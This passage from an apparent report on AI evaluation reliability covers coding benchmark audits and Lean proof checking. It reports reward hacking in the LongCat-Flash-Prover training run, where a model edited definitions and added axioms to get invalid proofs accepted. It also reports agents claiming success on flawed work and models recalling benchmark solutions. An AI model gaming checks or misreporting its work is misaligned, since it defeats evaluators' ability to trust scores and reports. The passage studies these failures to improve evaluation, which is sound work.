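| Bradley–Terry with a bias term | None, or a few trusted comparisons | Quality is unrelated to the biased feature, unless the judge sees several versions of the same content |

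An evaluator with too few labels for a useful correction can still test one of these assumptions by labelling outputs on which the judges agree, where shared errors are easiest to find. In the latent-class example, judges B and C agreed on 80% of the outputs and were both wrong on 15%, so about 19% of the verdicts they agreed on were wrong. If the mistaken accuracy estimates of 97% and 82% were right, fewer than 1% would be. If the evaluator labelled 50 randomly chosen outputs on which B and C agreed, they would find about nine shared errors, while the model predicts none or one.

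## Checking code by running tests

When a model writes a program, an evaluator can run it and compare the results with the expected ones, so the verdict doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. But somebody still has to write the tests, and a test suite, like a judge, can accept wrong programs and reject correct ones.

### How a coding task is scored

The best-known benchmarks of this kind are the SWE-bench family, which turn past repairs of open-source software into tasks. In these projects, someone describes a bug or missing feature in an issue, and a developer then submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code that often includes new tests. The original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*). Scoring a model on one task takes five steps.

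1. The evaluator restores the project's repository (its collection of code files) to its state just before the repair.
2. The model receives the issue text and the repository, but not the tests, and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code.
3. The evaluator applies the patch and adds the tests from the original pull request.
4. The fail-to-pass tests, which failed before the developer's repair and passed after it, must now pass.
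5. The regression tests, which passed both before and after the repair, must still pass.

The model gets credit for a task only if every test in both groups passes, and its score is the share of tasks for which it gets credit. This score is q in the pass-rate formula, and it equals the true accuracy p only if the tests make no errors or their errors cancel out.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset of SWE-bench that human experts had screened. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes the 500 as mostly simple bugs in a few well-known projects. Even after the screening, the tests were ones that developers had written to confirm one particular repair rather than to recognise every correct one.

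### A wrong function that passes its tests

The following Python function is supposed to say whether a year is a leap year.

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

Suppose the tests require False for 2023 and True for 2000 and 2024. The function passes all three tests but is wrong, because it returns True for 1900. Years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400, so 1900 was not a leap year.

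The tests have full line coverage, meaning they execute every line of the function. Coverage can reveal code that no test has run, but not a condition that the programmer forgot to write, because there is no line for it.

The function gives the wrong answer for three years in every 400. A random sample of 10 years would include at least one of those years about 7% of the time, a sample of 100 years 53% of the time, and a sample of 400 years 95% of the time. More tests make an undetected fault less likely, but only a proof or a test of every possible input can rule one out. One well-chosen test, such as the year 1900, is more useful here than 100 random ones.

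### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI selected 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

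The engineers found material flaws in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5% of all the problems they reviewed, the tests were too strict and required a particular implementation. In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the task description did not mention. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

One of the strict tests concerns pylint, a tool that analyses Python code. The issue asks for pylint's diagrams to show type hints. The developers' fix added a function named `get_annotation`, which the tests import. A model that solves the problem without a function of that name fails with an import error, even if its diagrams are correct.

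Tests can also check for fixes that the task description doesn't mention. In one task from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics, the original pull request fixed three problems with a function that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a modulo p. The task description covers only one of them, a missing solution at x = 0. Models often fixed that problem and then failed the tests for the other two.

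The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, not to all 500. OpenAI chose those problems because o3 often failed them, and a model may fail because a test rejects correct patches. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. The true share could be higher, because the audit did not examine the other 362 problems. Tests that are too weak make a problem easier to pass, so problems with this flaw were less likely to be audited.

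Aggarwal and Hu (2026) checked the whole benchmark for overly strict tests in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*. They asked two language models whether every reasonable repair would pass each task's tests, and flagged a task only if both models said no. On tasks with known answers, this method caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Across the benchmark, it flagged 117 of the 500 tasks, or 23%. Correcting for missed and wrongly flagged tasks with the pass-rate formula leaves the estimate at about 23%. However, Aggarwal and Hu measured the error rates on clear cases, and borderline ones may be harder to judge.

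In one flagged task, a date-selection form in the web framework Django crashes when someone submits an enormous year. The test requires the repaired code to return exactly "0-0-0", but the issue does not specify a return value. A patch that stops the crash by returning the submitted date fails the test.

Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the strict requirements and reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests of flagged tasks, and 61% now passed. But some patches would pass any weaker test. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches also passed. The 61% is therefore an upper bound on the share of these patches that were correct but rejected by the original tests.

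### Models that recall the original repair

OpenAI's audit also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that this parameter might have been added around Django 4.1, which was correct. It had apparently learned this from Django's release notes.

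OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about every task in the benchmark, with up to 15 turns to draw out details. Given a short piece of one task description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the condition that the developers had added. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function changed in another repair and quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the issue and the complete repair from little more than a task's identification number. GPT-5 could see the original repairs, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

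These examples show that each model had seen some of the tasks or their solutions, but not how much of its score came from recall. The two flaws reinforce each other because when a test requires an unstated name or value, a model that remembers the original repair can supply it, while a model that programs better but lacks that memory may fail. A newer model could then score higher because its training data included more about these projects.

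### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete repair word for word. The best reported score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that many of these tasks were also broken.

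An automated filter first examined the instructions, tests and earlier attempts for all 731 tasks and flagged 286, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, agents ran tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. Both percentages are shares of all 731 tasks, unlike the 59.4% in the first audit, but neither review covered in detail the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

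A model that scores 80.3% has passed about 587 tasks. The pipeline classed only 531 tasks as sound, and the engineers only 482. So at least 56 of the passes were on tasks considered broken, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some of those tasks had tests that checked too little. On others, models may have guessed or remembered what the tests required. Removing the broken tasks could therefore lower a model's score as well as raise it.

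OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. New tasks avoid some problems of old pull requests, but their descriptions can also be incomplete. *TestJack* (2026) examined DeepSWE, a benchmark whose task descriptions were written from scratch, and classified 29 of the 113 as underspecified.

### Flaws that lower scores and flaws that raise them

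Overly strict tests increase the false reject rate r and lower scores, while tests that miss part of the task increase the false accept rate a and raise scores. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks. The table classifies these tasks by their main defect.

| Main defect | Repaired | Removed | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading script or software environment fails | 228 | 19 | Lowers it |
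| Tests require something the instructions omit | 119 | 22 | Lowers it |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Lowers it |
| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 | Raises it |
| Instructions give away part of the solution | 18 | 4 | Raises it |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Varies |

By this count, 403 tasks had defects that tend to lower scores and 56 had defects that tend to raise them. The total is much larger than OpenAI's because it includes every task whose own files changed, and 223 of those changes affected only the files that control grading.

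Most of the repairs to instructions were short. In one task, the program had to use the name of an application's folder when it could not read the application's own name. Solutions from two model configurations returned "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample", so the revised instructions say to remove the ".app" ending. To check such edits, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the developers' patch wrote a solution from the revised instructions. Dan and colleagues kept an edit only if this solution passed the hidden tests.

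After the repairs, Claude Opus 5 passed 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. This is strong evidence that the tasks can now be passed, but weaker evidence that 99.4% of the patches are correct, because the engineers chose not to write new tests. They removed tasks whose tests they recognised as too weak, but any weak tests they overlooked remain. The original repairs are also older than the models, so the models may have seen them in training.

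### Wrong patches that pass

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so it can miss patches that break behaviour tested in other files. Wang and colleagues ran all the developers' tests on patches from three coding systems. On average, 7.8% of the patches that had passed the official check failed.

The researchers also had a language model compare each passing patch with the developers' patch and write tests that would pass on one and fail on the other. These tests revealed different behaviour in 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference is not always an error, since the issue may allow both behaviours. They inspected 77 of the differing patches and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. Together, the two weaknesses inflated the systems' scores by about six percentage points.

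One of the wrong patches was for a sympy function that creates points. With a certain option turned off, the function raised an error about imaginary coordinates even when there were none. The patch skipped the check whenever the option was off. It removed the false error and passed the official tests, but it also made the function accept points that did have imaginary coordinates.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a model to write stronger tests for all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The model wrote an initial set of tests, then added tests for code that was relevant to the repair but that no test had executed. It then wrote mutants, which are versions of the developers' patch with a subtle fault that all existing tests missed, and new tests to catch them. The initial tests rejected at least one previously passing patch on 190 problems. Covering more of the relevant code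 increased this number only to 198, whereas using the mutants to check more closely what the code did increased it to 251.

The final tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches from the 30 leading systems, or 19.8%. The first-place system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth. One task was to pass a database password to another program through a setting that accepts only text. The original test used a text password. A new test used a number and rejected 25 patches that did not convert it to text. Those patches are wrong only if a careful developer should have anticipated numeric passwords.

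Stronger tests can also be too strict, which is the problem that OpenAI found. Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests by hand, found overly strict ones for 53 of the 500 problems, and corrected those tests. Excluding those 53 problems reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%.

On SWE-bench Verified, weak tests and overly strict tests may cause errors of similar size. Stronger tests lowered the leading systems' scores by an average of 14.6 points, while Aggarwal and Hu estimate that overly strict tests lowered each leading system's score by at most 6.6 to 12 points. The two studies used lists of leading systems from different dates, so these figures cannot simply be added. Even if the errors cancelled on average, they would affect some systems more than others. Most of the 30 systems changed rank in both studies.

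### Patches that maintainers would refuse

A project may refuse a patch even if it is correct. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, review 296 patches written by models released between 2024 and late 2025. The maintainers were not told whether a person or a model had written each patch. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), they would have refused about half of the patches that passed the tests.

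Maintainers also disagree with one another and change their minds. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and the reviewers approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% counted as 50%. After this adjustment, the test-based scores were still 24.2 percentage points higher than the approval rates, with a standard error of 2.7.

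Reviewers refused patches for three main reasons: some did not solve the problem, some broke other code, and some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two are problems the tests clearly should have caught, since test suites are not designed to measure style. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because they had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after comments. Reviewers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, and newer models might do better.

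METR also asked the maintainers about 31 patches for 27 issues that had failed the tests. The maintainers would have accepted a patch for only one issue. This seems to conflict with the evidence of overly strict tests, but 27 issues from three projects is a small sample, and a maintainer might reject a patch that solves the problem because it is badly written.

Some newer benchmarks include such requirements in the score. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes 100 tasks by practising engineers in which a solution cannot pass if it has certain faults, chosen because a maintainer would refuse them. The grader must give the reference solution full marks and the unchanged repository zero. For nearly half of the tasks, it must also correctly classify alternative solutions, lazy ones and deliberate attempts to deceive it. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 67.3%, which leaves much more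 room for improvement than there is on SWE-Bench Pro V2. However, Pigott selected the tasks for their difficulty, so the lower score does not mean that the model is worse at typical work.

### What stronger tests can repair

Generating more inputs is easy, but the evaluator also needs to know the right output for each one. Testing the faulty leap-year function on a thousand random years will not reveal the fault if nobody knows which of them are leap years.

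A property-based test avoids this by checking a general rule on many generated inputs. For example, any 400 consecutive years contain exactly 97 leap years, but the faulty `is_leap` counts 100. The rule has to be one that the faulty code breaks. Leap years also repeat every 400 years, but `is_leap` satisfies that rule, so checking it would not reveal the error.

If a trusted program for the same task exists, the evaluator can run both programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs. ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, does this with a program that the model can run but whose code it cannot read. The model has to write a new program that behaves identically. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* explains that an agent generates the tests by exploring the original program, and that each test must pass on the original and fail on a dummy. Failing on a dummy shows only that a test is not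 trivial. Using the original as the reference gives the evaluator expected outputs for as many inputs as they want, but it also turns any bugs in the original into requirements.

Evaluators can measure how strict a test suite is by altering a correct solution and seeing which versions pass. *Veritas* (2026) did this for 33 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark. Of 133 altered solutions, 44 passed the official tests. Among these, 34 still met every stated requirement, and the other 10 violated one that the tests did not check. Counting all 44 as errors the tests missed would have overstated the true number more than fourfold.

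| Method | What it repairs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| More generated inputs | Untested cases | The expected outputs may be wrong |
| Property-based tests | The need for an answer to every input | A wrong program may satisfy the property |
| Comparison with a reference program | Missing expected outputs | The tests may require the reference's bugs or arbitrary choices |
| Tests that catch mutants | Tests that run code without checking its effects | The new tests may reject valid alternatives |
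| Loosening strict tests | Rejection of valid alternatives | Wrong programs may pass |

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* has an agent follow experts' instructions to write tests for each submitted solution. These tests can use whatever function names the solution uses, which would avoid the pylint problem. But some solutions may get harder tests than others, and the agent's mistakes affect the scores.

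### When the same model writes the code and the tests

Without hidden tests, a developer can ask the model to write its own. Suppose a model's code treats every fourth year as a leap year. The model writes `is_leap` as above and a test that requires True for 1900. The function passes this test, though a correct one would fail. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes this as a common-mode failure, in which two outputs agree because they share the same misunderstanding. Using a second agent helps only if it doesn't pick up the misunderstanding, which could happen if it reads the first agent's code. Even if it doesn't read the code, two copies of one model may misread the task in the same way.

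Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much seeing the code affects a model's ability to write tests that detect its faults. They collected faulty solutions to Python problems and asked five models to write tests for them. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. When the models wrote tests in a new conversation from the task description alone, they detected about 25% of the faults. When the faulty code was already in the conversation as the model's own answer, the models detected about 14%.

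Asking the models to reason first or to check their tests did not remove the difference. Line coverage was usually above 95% either way, so the difference did not come from running less of the code. The independent tests missed three-quarters of the faults, but the researchers had deliberately chosen faults that were hard to find, and both detection rates would probably be higher on ordinary errors.

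*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that when models saw faulty code, only 2.98% of the tests they wrote failed on it and passed on the corrected version. Developers often discard tests that fail on the current program because they assume the tests are wrong, but the survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) notes that this can remove the tests that expose a fault.

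Self-written tests can also be too strict. In an example from *VerifierBench* (2026), the model Qwen3.7 Plus wrote a program to check other agents' work. The task allowed agents to leave out a setting that had a default value, but the checker required it. The model had tested its checker only on examples that included the setting, so all its tests came out as expected. The checker rejected four of nine correct examples that the model had not seen.

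*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) examined 261,566 tests written by one model and found that only 0.06% contained a check that is true by definition. The tests tended to fall into two groups, those that most of the model's programs passed and those that most failed. A test that most programs fail may cover a demanding edge case or specify the wrong result, and the failure rate alone cannot distinguish the two.

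Agents that work on their own rely on such tests to decide when they have finished. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that ten agents tried to check their completed work 99.5% of the time. When a check reported an error, the error was real in about 93% of cases, but the agents repaired only about half of these real errors. Many other wrong solutions passed their checks.

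In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) studied what happens when a coding agent builds on its own earlier mistakes. They gave ten agents 280 series of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the last. The agents normally reported a request as complete once their own tests passed, but passing those tests barely lowered the chance of an undetected error. On average, the final code passed every hidden test in only 51% of the series. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the ten, succeeded on 96.5% of requests when no earlier request was still failing and on 78.1% when three or more were. Difficult requests tend to occur together, which explains part of this difference.

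Telling the agents only that verification had failed, and giving them one chance to repair the code, raised the average from 51% to 59%. After a successful repair, the next request was no more likely to fail than if the mistake had never happened. The agents could therefore correct some mistakes that their own tests had missed, but they learned of these failures from hidden tests written by the projects' developers.

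## Checking proofs by machine

A proof can rule out a fault that a set of tests might miss. Software can check a proof written in a formal language, where every step must follow fixed rules, without a judge's opinion or a list of expected outputs. This check only establishes that the proof is valid for a particular formal statement, so someone still has to make sure that the model has not tampered with the statement and that it matches the original problem.

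### Lean and its kernel

Lean is a programming language that also serves as a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. Every theorem in Lean has a formal statement of the exact claim and a proof of it. Authors can write both using definitions and theorems from Mathlib, a large shared library.

People and models rarely write out every logical step of a proof. They write short commands, many of which search for the missing steps, and Lean expands these into a complete proof. The kernel, a small program at Lean's core, then checks every step of that proof, so a faulty search command can waste time but cannot make a false theorem pass. Readers who trust the kernel therefore don't need to read the proof.

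The kernel accepts axioms without proof. Most mathematics in Lean uses only three standard axioms, but a file can declare more. If a file declares the theorem itself as an axiom, the kernel will accept the theorem without any real proof. Authors can also mark an unfinished step with the word `sorry`, which Lean treats as an extra axiom and normally flags with a warning.

### When 2 − 3 equals 0

Someone stating a simple exercise in Lean, such as proving that x = 3 if x − 3 = 0, has to choose what kind of number x is.

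```lean
theorem solve_int (x : ℤ) (h : x - 3 = 0) : x = 3
theorem solve_nat (x : ℕ) (h : x - 3 = 0) : x = 3
```

In the first theorem x is an integer, and in the second it is a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). `h` labels the assumption. Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean's subtraction on them returns 0 whenever the usual result would be negative.

| x | x − 3 for integers | x − 3 for natural numbers |
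|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

The first theorem is true, but the second is false because 0, 1 and 2 also satisfy the assumption. No model can prove the second theorem, so a benchmark that included it would record a failure for every model.

The same rule can make a problem too easy. Proving that 2ⁿ − n ≥ 0 normally requires showing that 2ⁿ is at least n. With natural numbers, the statement is trivial, because every natural number is at least 0. For the same reason, Lean would accept a proof of n − 2ⁿ ≥ 0, which is false in ordinary arithmetic. Division can cause a similar problem, since Lean defines 2/0 as 0.

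### The one step the kernel certifies

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traces the stages by which a problem becomes part of a benchmark score. The table applies these stages to the exercise above.

| Stage | In the example | What can go wrong | Does the kernel certify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem in ordinary language | "If x − 3 = 0, prove that x = 3" | The problem is false or ambiguous | No |
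| Formal statement | `solve_int` or `solve_nat` | The statement means something else | No |
| Proof attempt | A model writes a proof | The model changes the statement or adds assumptions | No |
| Kernel verdict | The kernel accepts or rejects the proof | A bug or shortcut bypasses the kernel | Yes, that the proof establishes the formal statement |
| Reported score | A program counts the accepted proofs | The program counts a proof the kernel never fully checked | No |

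One problem in ProverBench, a benchmark for Lean provers, has errors at the first two stages. It describes the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy with the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u stands for y − 2x. For n = 1, this gives x = 2, u = 1 and y = 5, but the left side of the equation is then 28 and the right side is 40. The source had swapped x and u. The correct formula, u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, gives x = 1 and y = 4, and both sides are 16. The formal statement copies the wrong formula and leaves out the definition of u, so u can be any integer.

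### Defects in five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that look for such defects and ran them on 13 released variants of five widely used benchmarks (miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench). When a program finds a risky operation, such as subtraction on natural numbers, it tries to prove that the operation is harmless in that statement and issues a warning if the attempt fails. The programs issued 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, they also produced machine-checkable evidence of a defect, such as a counterexample or a contradiction among the assumptions.

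Neither number is an error rate. Seven of the 13 variants are versions of miniF2F, so one bad statement can count several times. ProverBench accounts for 208 of the 398 certified defects, and nearly all of those appear to come from the use of axioms or unfinished proofs. Many warnings are also false alarms. When a language model reviewed the warnings for ProverBench, it dismissed 35% of them without dismissing any confirmed defect.

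The programs also miss errors because they can't check whether a sound formal statement matches the original problem. One problem required a proof of an inequality and the cases in which the two sides are equal, but the formal statement contained only the inequality, so a prover could get full credit without finding those cases.

Assumptions can also contradict each other. A problem in an early version of CombiBench assumed that no number smaller than N was a period of a certain sequence, which was impossible under the definitions in Lean. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a model could prove the theorem without doing the intended mathematics.

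To see how defects affect scores, the researchers hand-corrected 20 problems with certified defects. Two small open models, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B, had solved none of the original versions, which were unprovable, but solved three and two of the corrected ones, respectively. However, pass rates fell when the researchers tested provers on a version of ProofNet with its overly weak statements repaired. These tests show the direction of each effect but not its size across a whole benchmark, since the 20 problems were all known to be defective.

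The two kinds of defect do not simply cancel. Suppose a share t of the problems is trivial by mistake and a share u is unprovable. A model that solves a share p of the sound problems will score

q = t + p(1 − t − u)

which has the same form as the pass-rate formula. If t and u are both 0.10, a model that solves 40% of the sound problems scores 42%, and one that solves 95% scores 86%. The gap between them shrinks from 55 points to 44. With equal shares of both defects, the score is right only for a model that solves exactly half of the sound problems.

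A near-perfect score on a proof benchmark shows that few of its statements are unprovable. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5 Lean tools and tested it on PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems. It proved 669 of the 672 statements, so at most three can be unprovable. Any number of the formal statements could still be easier than the original problems. The model's training data may also have included solutions in ordinary language. The kernel checks whether a proof is valid, not whether the model devised or remembered the argument.

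### The LongCat-Flash-Prover case

Judges can become less reliable as the models they grade improve, as Zhou and colleagues found with mathematics solutions. How convincing a proof looks does not affect whether the kernel accepts it, so we might expect proof checking to stay equally reliable as models improve.

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat team, 2026) describes a training run that is evidence against this. The team used reinforcement learning to train a 560-billion-parameter model to write Lean proofs. They rewarded a proof if Lean accepted the file and the target theorem in it matched the original. Around step 80, the pass rate on the training problems rose sharply.

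The model had found ways to cheat. The check compared the theorem with the original, but the model could edit everything around it, including the imported files and helper definitions. A model needs some of this freedom to write legitimate proofs, for example to prove a smaller result first. But it can also use that freedom to change what the words in the theorem mean, or to add an axiom. Both methods work even if the kernel has no errors, because the kernel checks the theorem as the edited file defines it.

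The team wrote a stricter check that analyses the structure of the whole file and rejects forbidden changes. They then resumed training from step 80 with this check. The table compares the original model at step 100 with the retrained model at step 96, on the same 1,024 training problems.

| Requirements for acceptance | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the file | 97.9% | 69.8% |
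| The theorem also matches the original | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| The rest of the file also passes the stricter check | 27.9% | 48.7% |

The original model led by 29 points under the old check but trailed by 21 under the stricter one, so an evaluator who saw only the old pass rate would have kept the worse prover.

If the stricter check is right, the old one accepted 713 of the original model's 738 invalid attempts, a false accept rate a of 97%. For the retrained model, the old check accepted 203 of 525 invalid attempts, or 39%. The retrained model therefore still cheated at times, perhaps because the model at step 80 had already begun to cheat. The kernel had not changed, but the old check was far less reliable for the original model because the two models had learned to do different things in training.

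### Unfinished proofs that passed

A model can also benefit from an error in the software around the kernel. In some versions of Lean, one command could leave a proof unfinished without triggering the usual warning. Ammanamanchi and colleagues identify at least three published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that relied on this bug. Lean's developers have fixed it, but evaluators often keep using an old version because updating can break existing benchmarks.

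Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured the effect on PutnamBench. They had DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B either make independent attempts at each problem or follow a search procedure that directed more attempts towards promising ideas. For every proof that Lean accepted, they then used Lean to list the axioms it depended on, which reveals unfinished steps. The table shows how many of 659 problems the model appeared to solve and how many still counted as solved after this audit.

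| Method | Attempts per problem | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Guided search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Guided search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

Quadrupling the number of independent attempts seemed to solve five more problems, but the real gain was one problem. Guided search still did better than independent attempts after the audit. These counts come from single runs, so small differences could be due to chance.

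The researchers ran the same audit on two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a 7-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover, and found no unfinished proofs. Even DeepSeek's model had none among its accepted proofs on miniF2F or two collections of physics problems. Auditing one model on one benchmark therefore doesn't reliably predict how many false proofs there will be with a different model or benchmark.

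Some shortcuts are part of Lean's design. For example, a proof can use Lean's compiler for a calculation, but the compiler is much larger than the kernel, and people have used bugs in it to prove false statements. Evaluators can forbid this shortcut, but they will then reject some valid proofs that use it.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and volunteers have been translating them into Lean. In 2025 Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved the formal version of problem 124. The proof was valid, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount that the formal statement was weaker than the one Erdős intended. Nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. If the proof had been less trivial, the result could have passed for a solution to the original problem.

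In this case, a good prover helped to expose a bad statement. Ganguly and colleagues check for false statements systematically by having their system try to prove either a statement or its negation. On NTP4VC, a benchmark drawn from industrial software verification, it proved 588 of 600 statements and disproved nine. They also cite an earlier result on VERINA, a benchmark of programs with formal specifications, where Harmonic's system proved 160 of 189 statements and disproved 23. Because those 23 were false, a prover that got credit only for proofs could not have scored above 88%. This method finds false statements, but not true ones that are too weak, like the formal version of problem 124.

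A language model can catch both by comparing the formal statement with the original, but not reliably. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried this on 92 problems, most of which had known errors. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known errors, but about three in four of its warnings were false alarms. It was especially poor at judging whether a translation had changed the meaning of a problem. More recent models may do better, but a model that reviews its own translation may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error.

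Pegden (2026), in *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy*, describes such failures in early experiments where agents translated whole research papers into Lean. The agents often reported success even though one wrong definition, several layers below the main theorems, had changed what all those theorems meant. Lean accepted the proofs because they were correct for the definitions the agents had written.

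A high score for translation can have the same weakness. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* reports a score of 100% for translating the problems in miniF2F into Lean. The model had eight attempts at each problem, and a translation counted if Lean could read it and a language model judged that it kept the problem's meaning. The team had used the same two checks to select the model's training data. The score shows that the model can satisfy that judge, but it may overestimate how often the translations are right.

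### Protecting the statement and the verdict

The most direct defence is to let the model change only the proof. Ganguly and colleagues' system does this by locking everything in the file up to and including the theorem statement. This would have blocked much of the cheating in Meituan's training run. It also forces the model to put any helper results inside the proof, whereas Meituan's stricter check lets it write them separately.

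Checking proofs against a list of permitted axioms catches those that rest on unproved assumptions. Ganguly and colleagues do this with Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers that reprocesses the finished file separately from the software the model used during its search. A proof counts only if it has no unfinished steps and uses only permitted axioms, regardless of whether the model reports success.

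The final check should also run where the model cannot alter it. In Trellis, the system Pegden developed after his early experiments, a supervising program checks every proof on a separate copy of the software that the agents cannot access. Some evaluators add a second, independently written proof checker. The two are unlikely to share a bug, so this protects against errors in the kernel. If the formal statement is wrong, though, both will accept a proof of it.

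That leaves human reviewers to check the statement. Trellis reduces their work by identifying which definitions affect the meaning of the main theorems. A person approves these before the agents begin the proofs, and any later change requires new approval. Pegden tested the system on a paper about Ramsey numbers. The Ramsey number for s and k is the smallest n for which every network of n points contains either s points all connected to one another or k points with no connections between them. The finished translation had 12,854 lines, but to understand one of its main results, a reviewer had to read only the theorem and two short definitions.

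Even these take some expertise to review. A Ramsey number is defined as the smallest member of a set, and Lean returns 0 if the set is empty. The reviewer has to know this, and also that the set is never empty here.

Reviewers make mistakes too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticise the formal version of a textbook exercise on linear maps for omitting the condition that a space is finite-dimensional, which they consider essential. But the theorem also holds for infinite-dimensional spaces if one accepts the axiom of choice, one of Lean's three standard axioms, so the formal version differs from the textbook but is not false.

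### What a proof about software covers

For software, the formal statement is a specification, a precise description of what the program must do. A proof that a program meets its specification holds for every input the specification covers, but it gives no information about properties the specification leaves out.

The leap-year function from the previous section treats every fourth year as a leap year, so it misclassifies 1900. It still satisfies several reasonable specifications.

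| Specification | Does the faulty function meet it for every year? |
|---|---|
| It returns an answer without crashing | Yes |
| It returns True only for years divisible by 4 | Yes |
| It returns True for every year divisible by 400 | Yes |
| It returns True exactly when the year is divisible by 4 but not by 100, or is divisible by 400 | No |

Lean would accept correct proofs of the first three specifications. Only the last one reveals the fault, and writing it requires knowing the full rule. If a model had wrongly learned that every fourth year is a leap year, it could write the faulty function, a matching specification and a valid proof that they agree.

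A proof of a useful security property can leave just as much uncovered. Suppose it shows that single-threaded programs built from a certain library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That would usually cover far more inputs than anyone could test one by one. But it would not cover larger inputs or programs with several threads, and a program without memory errors can still give wrong answers.

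A proof may also be about a translation of the program rather than the program itself. Ganguly and colleagues had an agent solve programming exercises in the language Rust, then used a tool called Aeneas to translate the solutions into Lean. The translation preserves details that a purely mathematical version would omit, such as the largest number a 32-bit variable can hold, so a proof has to show that no calculation exceeds that limit. The researchers ran the Rust and Lean versions on the same inputs and kept 2,045 of 2,356 programs after all their checks. The kernel certifies the properties of the Lean version, but the evidence that the Rust version behaves the same way comes from tests.

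An agent then wrote specifications for these programs. Given 30 minutes for each, the prover proved 1,054 of a sample of 2,000, or 52.7%. It proved 84.1% of those about edge cases but only 31.0% of those that state explicit requirements for the program's inputs and outputs. A prover that chose its own specifications could therefore raise its score by choosing easier ones. Ganguly and colleagues prevent this by having a separate agent write and freeze each specification before the prover starts. The remaining 47.3% may be false or just hard to prove, so they cannot all count as failures by the prover.

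### Machine-checked mathematics

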